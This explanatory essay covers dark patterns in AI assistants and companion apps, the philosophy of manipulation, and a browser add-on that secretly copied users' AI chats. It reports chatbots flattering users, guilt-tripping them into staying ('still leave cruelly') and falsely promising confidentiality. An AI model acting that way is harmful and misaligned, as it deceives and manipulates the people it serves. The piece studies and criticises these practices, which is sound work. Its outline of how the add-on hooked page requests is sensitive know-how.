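# Dark patterns in AI assistants: covert data collection, steered choices and the loss of trust

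## What a dark pattern is, and what changes when the interface talks

A dark pattern, also called a deceptive pattern, is a design choice that deceives, pressures or manipulates users into acting against their own interests or wishes. Familiar examples come from websites: a subscription that takes seconds to start but requires a phone call to cancel, or a box that is already ticked when the visitor arrives. Researchers have recently applied the idea to AI assistants, products such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Meta AI that answer, advise or act for a user in conversation. These products run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate new text. The researchers also study companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which companies sell mainly as friends, partners or characters.

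People share lab results, money worries and half-written emails with AI assistants, and they often act on the answers. The company that runs the assistant, its provider, can use that trust to help them. The provider and other companies that obtain the conversation can also use that trust to collect data or push a purchase.

### Where the term comes from

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, proposed the term "dark pattern" in a July 2010 blog post while collecting examples for a conference talk. Designers already used "antipattern" for bad design that comes from laziness or error. Brignull (2010), in *Dark Patterns*, wanted a word for bad design made carefully, and with a good grasp of psychology, to get people to do things they would not otherwise do. His first examples included airlines that slip insurance into the basket, mailing lists that demand a long-forgotten password before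 letting anyone unsubscribe, and, offline, supermarkets that pack goods in different-sized bundles so that shoppers cannot compare prices. He left out outright scams, which he thought clumsy and easy to spot, and focused on the tricks of respectable companies.

Engadget's *'Dark Patterns' gives name and definition to scammy web design practices* (2010) covered the talk that September and said readers would recognise nearly all the examples. Brignull also started darkpatterns.org, now deceptive.design, to catalogue dark patterns. He chose memorable names and later admitted, in Deceptive Patterns' *Part 3*, that the result was "more of a rallying cry to action" than a rigorous classification. Other researchers have since produced many rival lists.

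The pre-ticked box is probably the simplest dark pattern. It works because people may not notice a choice that has already been made for them, and tend to keep it if they do. Deceptive Patterns' *Preselection* describes a ticked box on the donation page of Donald Trump's campaign that read "Make this a monthly recurring donation". The campaign later added a second ticked box for a further donation, and many donors paid again without meaning to.

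A hidden or laborious cancellation process affects customers later, once they are paying. Deceptive Patterns illustrates *Hard to cancel* with the New York Times, where subscribing took seconds but one tester had to talk with a customer service agent for about eight minutes to cancel.

Another dark pattern is "confirmshaming", which means wording the option to decline so that it shames the user. In 2018 the first-aid retailer MyMedic asked visitors for permission to send them notifications. According to Deceptive Patterns, one version of the link for declining read "No, I prefer to bleed to death", and the other made visitors say that they did not want to go on living.

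Amazon's Prime subscription combined two of these. The FTC, the US consumer protection and competition agency, accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people without their consent and deliberately making it hard to cancel. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, of which $1 billion was a penalty and $1.5 billion was refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. The order forbids a button that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Amazon insisted that it and its executives had always followed the law (Smith, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*, 2025).

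Even on the web, a team can end up with a deceptive page that nobody set out to make. Companies routinely run A/B tests, showing two versions of a page to different visitors and keeping the one that gets more sign-ups. Brignull pointed out in a later List Apart essay, *Dark Patterns*, that dark patterns do very well in such tests, so a team that keeps whichever version wins can end up choosing the deceptive one.

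### What stands between a question and an answer

Suppose someone with a bad back asks an assistant which mattress to buy. The question and answer pass through several pieces of software controlled by different companies, though the exchange looks like two parties talking.

The provider usually designs the web page or app that the user types into. Sometimes an operator does, meaning a business that builds its own service on a provider's model, such as a mattress shop with an advice bot. The designer chooses the buttons, the defaults (the settings that apply unless the user changes them) and the trackers, which are pieces of code from outside analytics or advertising companies that report what visitors do. All the older dark patterns from the web can be used here unchanged.

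The browser may also have an add-on, a small program from another company that the user installed to block advertisements or find discount codes. If the add-on has permission to read the page, it can read the question and the answer, and it may be able to change what appears on the screen. Its maker controls it, not the assistant's provider, and the user may have forgotten it is there.

Next, the provider's or operator's software assembles the text that the model will work from. This text begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. The provider writes one for its own app, and an operator writes one for its own service. A single line telling the model to favour one brand of mattress could tilt every answer. Outsiders can inspect some system prompts but not all. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company uses one at the start of every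 conversation in its Claude apps. For current models, it publishes only one version, which applies to some chats with web search turned off.

The software may also add notes from its memory of earlier chats, perhaps that the user sleeps badly and is short of money. The note about money could lead to a cheaper recommendation, but it could equally help someone sell the user a loan. The provider decides what the memory stores and when the model can use it, though users usually have some controls. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, added guidance in October 2026 on how memories should inform its models' understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

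Before a trained model answers anyone, its provider has chosen the training data and decided which kinds of answer training should reward. Those choices give the model its habits, such as agreeing readily or ending each reply with a question. Operators and users can instruct the model, but they normally work with the habits it already has.

If the assistant shows ads, another system chooses them and places them with the answer. The provider runs that system and sets its rules, while advertisers pay and specify whom they want to reach.

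A dark pattern can enter at any of these layers, and a promise about one layer does not cover the others. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, is a public set of rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that these rules describe the model and "not the entire product", which also includes memory, monitoring and other parts. Even a perfectly well-behaved model would not stop an add-on from copying the conversation.

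Users also find the layers hard to tell apart, because they receive one answer in one voice. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (a Washington digital rights nonprofit), gives shopping advice as an example. When ChatGPT suggests a product, the user cannot easily know whether the suggestion came from stored preferences, ordinary search results, a commission arrangement or a commercial incentive somewhere in training or ranking.

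### What conversation adds

Unlike a web form, a conversation has no fixed number of boxes to fill in, and people use it to talk about illness, debt and failing marriages, often naming other people. Joshi and colleagues argue that the chat format suggests privacy because it looks like a message to one person. They also draw on older research in which people responded socially to computers even though they knew they were computers. They do not measure how much more people disclose to an assistant than to a form, so the size of the effect is unknown. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat the human-like quality as a source of deception in itself and use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns".

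The second change is that the design now consists largely of sentences, which differ from chat to chat. MyMedic had two fixed wordings for its link, so a screenshot of each was enough to document them. An assistant might press one user to stay and let the next one go, or do both to the same user on different days. One screenshot then proves that the pressure can happen, but is little evidence of how often it does. Varying wording can also adapt to the reader, which a ticked box cannot do. This flexibility has benefits too. Zinke-Wehlmann (2026) argues that conversational systems may counteract manipulative design as well as contribute to it.

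Third, nobody may have intended the behaviour. Brignull's definition assumed a designer who acted deliberately, but a model trained towards broad aims, such as answers that people rate highly, can pick up habits that nobody requested. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, is the obvious candidate. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour its rules forbid, and that a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to mistakes in other situations. It treats such cases as serious bugs.

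Joshi and colleagues define dark patterns from the user's side, so something can count as one even if nobody intended the result. They also note that some platforms show patterns that others do not, which suggests that companies' choices matter even when nobody chose a particular sentence. This seems right, but the differences show only that providers have influence over the behaviour, not that they knew about it, and knowledge makes a large difference to blame. Assistants are also less different from websites here than they first appear, since A/B testing was already selecting tricks that website owners had not planned.

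### The 37 patterns of the Center for Democracy and Technology

In May 2026, Joshi and colleagues published the fullest list so far of dark patterns in AI assistants and companion apps. It has 37 patterns in five groups, counting separately the few that share an entry.

| Group | Patterns | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | 9 | Meta AI promised a tester that it "won't tell a soul" a secret, although the company can use what people type. |
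| Informationally misleading design | 8 | ChatGPT's reminder to take a break had a large black button for "keep chatting" and small plain text, "This was helpful", as the way out. |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | 4 | Replika gives rewards to users who log in on consecutive days. |
| False social and emotional connection | 7 | The companion app Cute AI labelled the choice to end a chat "still leave cruelly". |
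| Incentivized and coercive monetization | 9 | Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that only a paid account could open. |

Several of these patterns are familiar from earlier interfaces. Cute AI's label repeats the pattern of MyMedic's link in another setting, and the break reminder pairs a big button with small text, as cookie banners do. Meta AI's promise also has a precedent in platforms that imply that whatever people share with them will stay private. Joshi and colleagues regard sycophancy, in the fourth group, as new.

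The list comes from a literature review. The three researchers gathered dark patterns that earlier studies had named in other technologies, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and worked out what each might look like there. They illustrated these with press reports, published cases and some prompts they typed in themselves. They describe the examples as indicative, since the same prompt may get a different reply next time. They had seen no instance of two of the patterns: targeting users at moments of vulnerability, and charging them to avoid losing something they already have, such as a chat history. They describe several others hypothetically, as things a company could do.

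So the number 37 is a count of the kinds of trick, not a measure of how often users meet them. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* quotes a stronger claim from an interview with Luria, that dark patterns "aren't just common" but shape interactions with all the major chatbots. She may be right, but this study could not establish it. That would take an audit that counts dark patterns in a sample of conversations, or in many models' responses to a fixed set of prompts, as in the DarkBench benchmark.

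Some of the examples also stretch the term "dark pattern". When a tester asked which furniture suits a Feng Shui design, ChatGPT and Claude both asked for the room's dimensions. Joshi and colleagues classify this as "Privacy Zuckering", or prompting people to share more than they intended, though they grant that such questions can be helpful. A furniture salesman would have asked the same thing. In another test, ChatGPT offered to interpret a user's lab report and advised leaving out the name and ID number. They list this as an example of using a stressful moment to extract data. They also count hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence, as a dark pattern, though it is often hard to see who benefits from them. A catalogue of examples does not provide a test for telling service from exploitation in cases like these.

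The 37 patterns on the list concern what chatbots and their makers do, and none covers a browser add-on from an outside company that copies conversations.

A practice on the list is not necessarily illegal. Deceptive Patterns' *Dr Harry Brignull* names the European Union's Digital Services Act and the California Privacy Rights Act among the laws that refer to Brignull's ideas. Statutes differ in wording, but Joshi and colleagues describe the legal sense of the term as centred on unfair and deceptive trade practices that induce a person to give up something of value, such as money or data. Design researchers use the term more broadly, to include psychological harms and harms that build up slowly, which may fall outside consumer law altogether. The practices that the FTC alleged against Amazon fit both senses, because customers paid for subscriptions they did not want. Cute AI's "still leave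 cruelly" easily fits the design sense, but the legal sense is harder to apply if the user stays another ten minutes and pays nothing, because it is less clear what the company took.

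## How to tell a service from exploitation

Researchers define dark patterns differently. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, compared 19 definitions from academic papers, regulators' reports and legislation. Eight left out the designer's role, and ten mentioned neither a benefit to the company nor a harm to the user. Some definitions did not fit the examples given with them. Brignull, for example, described dark patterns as tricks, but it is hard to find the trick in a link that reads "No, I prefer to bleed to death", because the visitor can see exactly what the company is doing.

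Philosophers have studied the closely related question of how manipulation differs from acceptable influence. They disagree too, but their disagreements help show what a practical test has to cover.

### Five kinds of influence

Suppose a mattress shop runs an advice bot and wants a customer with a bad back to buy its most expensive model. It could try any of these:

| Kind of influence | How it works | What the shop might do |
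|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Gives reasons or incentives that the customer can weigh and turn down | Explain why a firmer mattress may suit her, and offer a free trial |
| Nudging | Arranges the options so that one is easier to choose | Put the expensive model at the top of the list |
| Deception | Causes a false belief | Claim that only two are left when the warehouse is full |
| Coercion | Removes every acceptable alternative | Refuse to deliver the bed she urgently needs and has already paid for unless she buys the mattress too |
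| Manipulation | Interferes with how she makes up her mind | Work out from her messages when she is most frightened about her back, and show the offer then |

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish persuasion, coercion and manipulation by how each affects a person's decision-making. Persuasion appeals to it openly. Coercion leaves it intact, since the person understands why she gave in. Manipulation subverts it, so she may not fully understand afterwards why she acted as she did. They treat nearly all deception as manipulation, but a manipulator can also use only true statements.

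Nudging is hard to classify as a service or exploitation. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term for features of a setting that predictably change what people choose without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. A cafeteria nudges people when it puts fruit at eye level. An employer nudges staff when it enrols them in a pension unless they object, which relies on the same inertia as a pre-ticked box.

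*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026), argues that deliberate steering can be manipulative even when some steering is unavoidable. Some defenders of nudges disagree, because a surgeon has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first, and an assistant has to name some mattress first. The entry compares this to a crowded subway train, where Jones cannot avoid bumping into other passengers but is still not entitled to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

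Inevitability therefore can't excuse every arrangement, but this leaves open which deliberate arrangements are wrong, and Noggle reports no consensus on that. Susser and colleagues propose that a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. They accept nutrition labels because everyone understands their purpose. They are less sure about Minnesota, which tried to improve tax compliance by telling residents that 90% of them already paid. The figure was true, but the purpose of sharing it may have been hidden.

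### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Susser and colleagues treat hiddenness as the one strictly necessary condition for manipulation. They start from the idea that people are at least part-authors of their decisions when they act on reasons they recognise as their own. Someone who notices an outside influence can weigh, discount or resist it, and it then becomes one more consideration in her own decision. She cannot do this with an influence that she is unaware of and could not easily discover, so hidden influence takes away some of her authorship. Manipulation usually works by exploiting biases or emotions, and it is more worrying when tailored to one person's weaknesses. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by the same three authors, builds these means into a shorter definition of online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits vulnerabilities in decision-making.

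They illustrate the argument with a man who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of him are tempting him, not manipulating him. Other friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that he worries about his weight and will see them. These friends are manipulating him, even though he agrees that he should stay sober.

An influence can be open in this sense even if nobody explains the psychology behind it. Smokers know roughly why a cigarette packet carries a graphic warning, but they would rightly feel manipulated if they learned the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to put it there. Users of an assistant similarly assume that its recommendations respond to their questions, and an undisclosed commission would make that assumption false.

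In an account first published in 1996, Noggle defines manipulating people as trying to make them fall short of certain ideals for their mental states. Beliefs should be true, desires should aim at things we have reason to want, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters. Manipulation, by this definition, does not have to be secret.

The two accounts lead to different conclusions about Cute AI, the companion app that labelled the choice to end a chat "still leave cruelly". The label is probably not manipulation on the hidden-influence account, because the user can read it and easily guess its purpose. On Noggle's account it is manipulation, because closing an app is not cruel and guilt about it is misplaced.

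Susser and colleagues reply that the company has coerced a user who cannot resist the guilt, while a user who can resist but does not has simply acted on a bad reason. This seems too simple. A user who stays another ten minutes out of guilt has not been forced, but calling the guilt "a bad reason" leaves out that the company created it and profits from it. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are standard examples of manipulation in ordinary speech, even though their targets usually notice them.

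Noggle's original account also has difficulty with nagging, which can wear people down without giving them any false belief or misplaced emotion. In 2025 he widened the account to define manipulation as inducing a mistake, which can be either a faulty mental state or an action against one's own better judgement (akrasia). In his encyclopedia entry, he leaves open whether this will convince others.

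Whether disclosure is enough depends on how this dispute is resolved. If manipulation must be hidden, honest disclosure ends it, but if it consists in producing misplaced emotions, a company can disclose everything and still manipulate. Joshi and colleagues point out that people who know they are talking to a chatbot can still become attached to it. The hidden-influence account works well for secretly paid recommendations, where the user's ignorance is most of the problem, but poorly for companion apps.

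### Can a model manipulate without intending to?

Susser and colleagues also hold that manipulation requires intent. One could object that a language model therefore cannot manipulate anyone, because it has no intentions.

Models may have no intentions, but other philosophers dispute that manipulation requires much intention. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty. Joan does not consciously want this, yet it seems natural to call her behaviour manipulative.

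The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry applies the problem to an algorithm that, like an A/B test, keeps whatever increases purchases or engagement, including methods we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would say such a system manipulates in a looser sense. Another option is to attribute the manipulation to designers who did not take enough care to prevent it.

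That last option suits assistants best, because the provider decides what training rewards and can test the resulting model. Susser and colleagues allow for this by defining a "manipulative practice" as a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. That definition can be applied to a training method without taking any view of the model's mind. And a company that discovers its model is making users feel guilty for leaving, and does nothing about it, has chosen to let this continue.

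### Who loses, and what

Mathur and colleagues set out four grounds, or "lenses", for objecting to a design. The most familiar is individual welfare, meaning that the company benefits from the design while the user loses money, privacy, time or attention. Its weakness is that it can be difficult to say what the user would otherwise have wanted, because people's preferences shift and are hard to measure, and all marketing shapes them to some degree.

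Autonomy is a separate reason to object to manipulation. People have a claim to decide for their own reasons, even when someone else's choice would leave them no worse off. This explains the objection to secretly steering a customer towards a good mattress. But the principle is broad enough to cover some influences that help people, and it assumes more time and information than most people have when they decide. The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation undermines autonomy at all, since the victim still makes the choice.

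A design can also harm people who never used it. Some games encourage players to spam their friends with invitations, which a player may consider a fair trade but the friends do not. False claims of scarcity make shoppers distrust honest shops. An assistant can harm the spouse or colleague whose troubles a user describes. The remaining ground for objecting to a design is that it undermines the aims of existing law. Researchers can measure this more easily than the other grounds, but it does not explain why the law should have those aims.

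### When information leaves its context

Privacy needs a more specific account because users often want to share information. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* gives an example: many patients would not mind their doctor sending their records to another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company.

This example is based on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information and treats secrecy as only one special case. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) describes any flow by five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition on which it passes, such as "in confidence" or "with consent". The norms of a setting like medicine or friendship determine what is acceptable for each of the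 five. When a user asks an assistant about a blood test, the user is both subject and sender, the provider receives medical information, and the condition is presumably that it will help to answer the question. If an advertiser receives the same sentence, the flow is different because the recipient has changed.

The way data is used can also change. Facebook asked people for phone numbers to secure their accounts, then used the numbers to target advertisements (Narayanan, Mathur, Chetty and colleagues, 2020, *Dark Patterns: Past, Present, and Future*). Nissenbaum's list has no entry for use, though she writes that she is increasingly persuaded that it should have one. Assistants strengthen the case for adding it, since a provider can take a conversation it collected to answer a user's question and use it for advertising without the data leaving the company.

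Nissenbaum presumes that breaking a norm is wrong, then tests that presumption by weighing the interests of those affected, wider values such as fairness and freedom, and the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers other people too. The same concern for health can justify telling public health officials about an infection against the patient's wishes. She gives established norms the benefit of the doubt but concedes that some may have lasted because they suit the powerful.

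New technology also creates information flows that no norm covers. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, call this a lacuna and say it should be weighed the same way as a breach. Many assistant features probably create such flows, since shared expectations have had little time to form.

### Four questions

Agreement on a definition may not be necessary. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often more useful to pick out the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint, and ask whether that feature is a problem. The accounts above suggest four questions to ask about any part of an assistant:

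1. Whose interest does it serve when the user's and the provider's interests conflict?
2. Would the user accept it if someone explained it fully?
3. Does it take more data, or apply more influence, than the task needs?
4. Can the user refuse at little cost?

The question about conflict comes from the welfare lens. It is about conflict because most features help both the user and the provider most of the time, and a provider can truthfully say so.

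Asking whether users would accept a practice if it were fully explained to them exposes hidden influence and unexpected flows of data. A click on "I agree" is poor evidence that they would. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) argues that even clearer privacy policies would not fix this kind of consent, because it assumes that people can understand every relevant fact at the moment they agree. It is better to describe the practice to people in detail and ask what they think. Two large studies by Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum did something similar with short descriptions of data practices, and found that people's judgements were sensitive to all five elements of a flow.

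Whether an assistant collects "more than the task needs" depends on the purpose for which the user shared the information. The task may need more than the bare minimum of data, which Nissenbaum rejects as a definition of privacy. A puzzling illness, for example, may call for a full medical history. Noggle's ideals give a rough measure for influence, in that a warning should be about as alarming as the danger.

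How hard it is to refuse matters because some pressure is completely open. Nagging, confirmshaming and an eight-minute call to cancel could all still work on users who had been told exactly how they work.

A reasonable rule is that a feature exploits users if it favours the provider at their expense and does so through concealment, excess or making refusal difficult. Both parts are necessary. A high subscription price favours the provider, but it is ordinary trade if the company states it openly and people can easily decline. The friends who posted about calories concealed what they were doing and may have wronged the drinker by bypassing his judgement, but they did not exploit him, because they gained nothing at his expense. When a conversation concerns other people, the questions about explanation and excess apply to them too.

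### Four hard cases

**Asking for room dimensions.** ChatGPT and Claude asked the tester with the Feng Shui question about the room's dimensions, the existing furniture and the budget. The task calls for these details because furniture has to fit the room and the budget, and almost anyone would accept that explanation. If the user can ignore the questions and still get general advice, asking them is a service.

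Asking the user for information would stop being a service if the assistant withheld all advice until the user answered, or kept asking for details that didn't affect its advice. Joshi and colleagues worry mainly about persistent requests of this kind. How the provider later uses the answer should be checked separately. An advertiser could use a budget given for choosing a sofa to decide how much to charge, and few users would agree to that.

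ChatGPT offered to interpret users' lab reports after they asked general questions about lab results. It needs the test values to give a specific answer, but not the user's name or ID number, so its advice to leave those out reduces unnecessary data collection. Users can also decline by ignoring the offer. On this evidence the offer is a service too, although the Center for Democracy and Technology lists it as a dark pattern.

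The timing is somewhat suspicious, because a worried person may agree to more than usual. Susser and colleagues make a similar point about Uber's messages telling drivers that they are close to an earnings goal. They do not consider these messages manipulative, but they would worry if Uber secretly timed them to drivers' unpaid bills. Joshi and colleagues describe a design that would be harder to defend, in which a pop-up invites people to create an account and upload files only after they have asked about something sensitive. If the provider could read the file without an account, the account is for the provider's benefit, and the user's anxiety makes them more likely to create one.

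An assistant with memory switched on by default saves the user effort by remembering details such as an allergy or a preferred writing style. Memory also gives the provider a fuller profile of the user and makes it harder to switch to a competitor, which would have to start from nothing. The user's and provider's interests conflict over things the user would rather the assistant forgot. Someone who mentions a divorce while asking for legal advice may not want it to affect the help she gets with a job application. People expect a doctor to remember what they say and a stranger to forget it, but an assistant is not quite like either, so there seems to be no settled expectation about what it should remember.

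A feature that is on by default can still be a service, as automatic pension enrolment shows. An assistant's memory is a service if the provider explains it when it first operates, limits what it keeps and lets users turn it off without losing anything else. A provider that turns memory on without telling users and keeps everything fails to explain the feature and probably keeps too much. Bundling data consent with other functions also penalises users who refuse. Joshi and colleagues cite a researcher who turned off ChatGPT's "data consent" option and lost two years of work when the system deleted the chat history.

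**A labelled advertisement that is also the best option.** Suppose the assistant shows a customer a clearly labelled ad for a mattress that is also the best one for her. She ends up with a true belief and a good bed, so Noggle's account gives little reason to object. But a good result does not excuse the method, as the calorie articles showed, and here the customer's interests happen to match the advertiser's. The more important question is what the assistant would have shown her if the best mattress had come from a company that had not paid.

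The ad passes if payment buys only a separate, marked space and cannot affect the answer, because the customer knows what it is and can scroll past it. If payment also moves the mattress up the assistant's own list of recommendations, the ad's label does not disclose that, and the arrangement fails even when it recommends the right mattress. It also fails if the system used what she had said about her pain to choose when to show the ad, unless she knew about that and would have accepted it. Even with a label, she may not discount the ad. She cannot tell from one conversation which arrangement is in place, but an auditor with access to the system could run the same requests with and without the payment and compare the answers.

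## How outside companies obtain private conversations

Someone who asks an assistant about back pain knows that the provider will receive the question, but other companies can obtain it too. Security researchers have documented two ways this happens through the browser. The maker of a browser add-on can copy the whole conversation as it passes through the page. The assistant's own website can also load trackers that send the chat's title, and sometimes the question itself, to analytics or advertising companies.

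### The add-on that copied chats

In December 2025, Koi Security reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free add-on for the Chrome and Edge browsers, was copying its users' conversations with AI assistants. Koi sells software for detecting risky add-ons. A VPN (virtual private network) sends a user's traffic through another computer so that websites cannot see where it comes from, and many people install one for privacy. At the time, Urban VPN Proxy had about six million users on Chrome, 4.7 stars from 58,000 reviews, and a "Featured" badge, which Google awards only after reviewing an add-on.

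Koi found that the copying began with version 5.5.0, which Urban released on 9 July 2025 with the feature switched on by default. Chrome and Edge update add-ons automatically, so people who had installed the VPN long before received the new code without doing anything.

The copying worked in four steps:

1. The add-on watches which sites the user opens. When the user visits an assistant on its list, it inserts a script into the page. Urban had a separate script for each assistant, with names such as chatgpt.js, claude.js and gemini.js.
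2. The script replaces two functions, fetch() and XMLHttpRequest, that web pages use to exchange data with their servers. The page looks and works as usual, but everything it sends or receives through them now passes through the add-on's code.
3. The script picks out the user's prompts, the assistant's replies, the times, the conversation's ID and the model used, and hands them to another part of the add-on.
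4. That part, which runs in the background, compresses the data and sends it to Urban's servers.

Encryption protects a message on its way between the browser and the provider, but it does not stop a script inside the page from copying the text, which is still readable there. The provider receives an ordinary request and probably has no sign that anyone else has a copy.

Koi says the add-on targeted ten assistants but names eight: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI. The add-on copied conversations whether or not the VPN was connected. Koi found no setting that turned the copying off, so users had to uninstall the add-on to stop it.

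Urban also advertised a feature called "AI protection", which warned users before they sent an assistant personal details such as an email address or phone number. The add-on copied conversations whether this feature was on or off, so a user could see a warning about giving ChatGPT an email address while the add-on sent the same text to Urban.

There is little doubt about the copying itself. Koi has a commercial reason to publish alarming findings about add-ons, but it also published the file names and server addresses, which other researchers can check, and Urban states in its privacy policy that it collects "prompts and outputs".

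Koi found the same code in three more products from the same publisher, on both browsers:

| Add-on | Type of product | Users on Edge | Users on Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Ad Blocker | Ad blocker | about 6,500 | 10,000 |
| Urban Browser Guard | Security tool | about 12,600 | 40,000 |
| 1ClickVPN Proxy | VPN | about 36,500 | 600,000 |
| Urban VPN Proxy | VPN | about 1.32 million | 6 million |

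These add up to just over eight million. Koi calls this the number of affected users, but that claim is too strong. Antipov (2026), in *Бесплатный VPN с двойным дном*, a report for the Russian security site SecurityLab, points out that installs are not the same as victims and that nobody outside the company that collected the conversations knows how many there are. Some of the eight million may never have opened an assistant in the browser where they installed the add-on, and some people may be counted twice because they use both browsers. The count may also leave out anyone who removed the add-on before December.

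### Where the copies went

Koi describes Urban Cyber Security, which operates Urban VPN, as affiliated with BiScience, a data broker. The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) reports that BiScience owns Urban Cyber Security. Data brokers collect personal data, usually without dealing directly with the people concerned, and sell it or products made from it.

BiScience already dealt in browsing histories. Researchers including John Tuckner of the security firm Secure Annex had documented that it collected them from millions of people and tied them to lasting device identifiers, which can make it possible to identify those people. The company also supplied other developers with code for collecting such data through their own add-ons.

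In January 2025 an anonymous researcher accused BiScience and its partners of exploiting an exception in Google's rules for add-ons. The rules allow an add-on to use browsing data that its main function needs, and the researcher argued that these companies therefore built features that appeared to need it. Urban's AI protection would fit this pattern, since a tool that looks for phone numbers in prompts has to read them, but nobody has shown that Urban built it for that reason.

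Koi states that Urban's conversations were "sold to advertisers", but its technical evidence traces the data only as far as Urban's servers. The rest comes from the privacy policy, in which Urban wrote that it disclosed AI prompts "for marketing analytics purposes" and that BiScience used raw browsing data, which Urban defined to include prompts and replies, to produce insights for business partners.

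That is strong evidence that Urban intended commercial use of the chats, but it does not identify any buyer or show what a buyer received. The policy's description of BiScience's data as raw is also hard to reconcile with Urban's promise to filter out identifying details and aggregate the data, even though Urban admitted that it could not guarantee removing everything sensitive. The Decoder's *Security researchers catch "privacy" browser extensions siphoning AI chats* more cautiously describes the company as "potentially selling" conversations. Antipov notes that it has not been publicly established how much data, if any, went to other companies, or on what commercial terms.

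### What Urban told its users

According to Antipov, Urban denies collecting conversations secretly. It has a point, because it updated its privacy policy to cover prompts and replies on 25 June 2025, two weeks before it released the code. The policy still covered them when Tom's Guide reviewed the service in 2026 for *Urban VPN has released its own in-house protocol*, and Urban said it collected them with users' consent, which they could withdraw.

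Urban disclosed different details in different places. In the setup prompt, it listed "ChatAI communication" among the things that the add-on processed, and gave the reason as "to provide these protections". It mentioned marketing only in the privacy policy. On the Chrome Web Store page, where people decide whether to install, Urban declared that it did not sell data to third parties outside approved uses, and referred to "website content" without specifying AI chats.

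Urban has the most difficulty accounting for people who installed the add-on before July 2025, because Koi found that they never saw the new setup prompt. They could have read something like the April 2025 Chrome Web Store listing for *Urban Browser Guard*, in which Urban explained that, with consent, it would collect search results pages, pages visited and clicks, and share them with business partners in an "aggregated, anonymized format". Users who agreed to this accepted a good deal of tracking, but could hardly have foreseen that the company would copy whole conversations.

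New users had a better chance of finding out about the copying, but they still could not decline it and keep the VPN. Urban VPN fails on all four questions for telling a service from exploitation. The copying served the company at the user's expense, few people would have accepted it after a full explanation, a VPN does not need to read chats, and refusing meant giving up the product.

Google forbids add-ons to transfer user data to data brokers, so the "Featured" badge also raises doubts about Google's review. Either its reviewers missed the code, which copied conversations with Google's own Gemini and other assistants, or they saw it and did not object. All four add-ons were gone from the Chrome store by 18 December 2025, three days after Koi's report, and from the Edge store by 23 December. According to The Hacker News, it is unclear whether Google removed them or Urban withdrew them,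 although Google had taken away the badges a day earlier.

Nearly a year later, TechRadar's *Urban VPN under legal scrutiny* reported that lawyers were looking into claims on behalf of Californian users. On 3 December 2026, the federal court for the Northern District of California registered Rapoport v. Urban Cyber Security. The plaintiff, a California resident, alleges that the company intercepted conversations in real time, even when the VPN was not connected, and profited from them. She or he relies on Koi's investigation and asks the court to treat the suit as a class action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. These are allegations so far, and a trial might reveal who received the conversations, which the public evidence does not show.

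### Add-ons with less to disclose

Urban is an identifiable company with a published privacy policy, but other add-ons have taken conversations with less pretence of permission. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900k users* describes add-ons that requested permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable data" to improve the product. They worked as users expected, but about every 30 minutes they also sent complete prompts and replies, and the addresses of open tabs, to servers the attackers controlled. Some researchers saw that uninstalling one add-on opened a page promoting its companion, though this may not have happened every time.

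This case is closer to ordinary theft than to a dark pattern, and Brignull would probably have left it out of his original collection as an outright scam. But the request for consent is itself a dark pattern. The add-on asked permission for something that sounded harmless, and users who clicked "allow" had no way to know it would take something else.

Both cases depend on permission to read the pages a user visits, which many useful add-ons need. A password manager has to read pages to find the login form, and a grammar checker has to read what its user writes. A user who grants an add-on access to every site also gives it access to the assistant's site, perhaps years before opening an account there. After Koi's report, Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* advised anyone with Urban's add-ons to assume that their chats since 9 July might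 have been compromised.

### How a chat title reaches a tracker

Trackers need no add-on because the assistant's own website loads them. Website owners usually install them to count visits or see which advertisements bring in customers. Each time someone opens a page, the tracker sends a short report to its maker, such as Google or Meta. The report typically includes the page's address and its title, the text shown on the browser tab.

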